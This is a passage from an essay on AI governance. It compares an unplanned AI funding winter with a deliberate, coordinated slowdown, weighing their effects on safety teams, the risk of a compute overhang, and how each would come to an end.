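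This would not be a complete surprise, because researchers could test the new algorithms on small models during the winter and use the results to predict what a large one would do. The hyperscalers would probably also pay for some larger training runs from their other income, which would spread out the jump. But experienced safety staff could move into other work during a long winter, and many might not return in time.

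### An unplanned winter and a deliberate slowdown

A deliberate slowdown of the kind Dario Amodei called for in September 2026 could delay dangerous AI as much as a funding collapse would, but companies would still have money and could keep their safety teams. They could also test existing models on the chips they weren't using for new ones. Governments could limit the most dangerous work, such as AI systems improving themselves, and leave medical research alone, whereas investors fleeing the industry would not distinguish between the two.

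A deliberate pause and an AI winter would also end for different reasons. A government or a group of companies could keep a pause in place until the next model passed certain tests. A winter would end when investors expected to make money again, whether or not anyone had made the technology safe.

However, a winter doesn't depend on anyone agreeing to it, so it would stop even a reckless company that relied on outside investors. A deliberate slowdown works only if rivals join it and can check that the others are keeping their word. The developers' own pauses in 2026 lasted weeks, and Anthropic's withdrawal of its earlier promise shows how hard it is for one company to commit while others carry on. A winter would do little to restrain a state programme or a hyperscaler with plenty of its own money, so it could not replace an agreement that covered them.

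A badly designed slowdown could also cause a larger jump than a winter would. During a funding collapse, companies stop buying chips and the old ones wear out. If companies agreed only to stop training larger models, they could keep buying chips and improving their algorithms, then use both once the agreement ended. An agreement could prevent this by limiting how much computing power companies accumulate, or by letting them increase the size of training runs only in small steps, with tests after each one.
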